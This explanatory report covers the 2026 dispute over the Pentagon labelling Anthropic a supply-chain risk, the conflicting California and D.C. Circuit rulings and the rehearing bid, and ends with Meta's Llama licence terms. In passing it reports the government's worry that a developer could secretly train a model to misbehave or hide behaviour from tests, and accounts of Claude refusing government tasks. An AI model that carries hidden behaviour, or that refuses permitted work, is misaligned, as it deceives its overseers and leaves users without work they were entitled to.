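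Anthropic gave the Pentagon a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser terms than ordinary customers got. By January 2026 those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms at first. It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

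That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, where a mistake could be grave. It kept the surveillance restriction because it worried that AI was capable of things that existing law was not written to address.

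On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

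In US procurement law, a supply-chain risk is the danger that someone will tamper with a product before or after the government gets it. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. Neither case concerns the June export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed under other laws.

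### How officials could want a model they called a risk

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to label Anthropic a risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods the country needs, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The threats seem contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

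They fit together if officials were worried about Anthropic's control over the model. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation is in trouble if it refuses halfway through, and commanders will rely more on a more capable model. The Pentagon could remove that danger by removing either the restrictions or Claude. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche gave roughly this explanation in April, when he said the military needed "full access" to any Anthropic models in its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the litigation, likewise objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

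This explains the Pentagon's hard line in contract talks and would explain choosing another supplier, but it does less to explain a fear that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. Once the Pentagon had installed the model, Anthropic could not change it or see what the Pentagon asked it, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two restrictions. The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to misbehave, whatever the contract said. If officials believed that, a signed contract would not have reassured them, and forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would have been reckless.

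Their actions also suggest that they were not very afraid of sabotage. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government also told the California court that one of the designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. Someone who expected Anthropic to poison its models would be unlikely to want code from them in such a system, though the Pentagon kept the option of forbidding this use in other ways.

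The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Claude Mythos Preview by April. That use is much less compatible with a worry about sabotage than with a worry about refusals in combat, since a model that refuses to look for a software flaw causes delay rather than deaths.

The Pentagon's eagerness to keep Claude is some evidence that the model was useful. The designation adds almost no evidence of usefulness, because officials could have applied it to a weak model from a supplier they distrusted. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings customers cannot inspect.

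### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms and offering to help the customer switch if they cannot agree.

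She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press".

The Pentagon's paperwork weakened its case. Michael wrote the four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon did not record which milder measures it had considered, although the law requires it to tell Congress. Its reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger from new versions.

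The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. Lin answered that Anthropic had also kept its restrictions for two years without penalty, and that the first mention of a supply-chain risk came after the argument had reached the newspapers. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand and criticised it publicly within the same few weeks, so the timing doesn't show which one the government was reacting to. Hegseth and Michael's language is better evidence, and it supports Lin.

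Lin struck down the designation and the order against doing business with Anthropic, which the government admitted no law had authorised. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue, section 4713 of title 41, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority counted such training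 as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said that whether the law applied depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority had two main pieces of evidence that Claude might be unreliable for military use. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in a military operation. The California record makes both look weaker. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also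 told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

By the time of the ruling, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden, so the concern has some basis, though it applies to every company that trains models. Unlike other suppliers, Anthropic had refused to agree to all lawful uses, which made a conflict over a particular task more likely.

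The majority's reading of "manipulate" could reach much further than AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that an online software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting on similar grounds, thought "otherwise manipulate" should mean something like the sabotage and malicious tampering listed just before it. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

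Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude without labeling the company a security threat. The majority doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. It also accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude entirely without reviewing each use separately. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, but the majority held that following them would not have changed the result, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

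| | California court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Bad intent needed | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two statutes are worded differently, so the courts could reach different results without disagreeing about the law. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling. But the judges disagreed about why officials had acted, though they were looking at largely the same events.

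The one surviving designation is enough for Anthropic to lose the Pentagon's business, because the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work. Other agencies may still use Anthropic's products, and Lin's permanent injunction still protects the company from the wider ban, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

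### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority applied a law aimed at hostile foreigners to "every government contractor" and ignored plain evidence of retaliation. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the required notice and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process.

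On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. It said the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept if the majority's reading covers any supplier that can update or switch off its software.

Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are encouraging for Anthropic, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the rehearing requests that the court turned down. The court does not seem to have made a decision by early December, so the designation remains in force.

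### Licence terms for Meta's Llama models

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but the licence does not let everyone use them. Since Llama 2 was released in July 2023, companies have needed Meta's permission, which it may refuse, if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This rule affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies, several of which compete with Meta. It does not apply to a criminal running the model on a rented computer, who would have far fewer users.

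Meta put the same limit on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone, and on one with 405 billion. A term that a developer puts on every model is equally likely to appear whether or not the model is dangerous, so it is not evidence of danger.

Meta loosened another term as its models improved. Its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred customers from using the models' output to improve other language models. With Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time, Meta allowed this if the new model's name started with "Llama". A company worried mainly about spreading dangerous abilities would have been more likely to tighten the rule.

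Meta excluded Europeans for legal reasons. In September 2024 it released two Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, but did not license them to people living in the EU or companies based there. That summer it had said it would hold back such models because European regulation was too unpredictable. It was also arguing with European privacy regulators at the time about training AI on its users' posts. All the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 could interpret images, so the exclusion covered them all.

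Europeans could still download Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that handled only text. They could also use products that companies elsewhere had built with the excluded models. Anyone outside the EU could download the weights and use them against a European target, so the exclusion would have done little to protect Europeans if the models had been dangerous.
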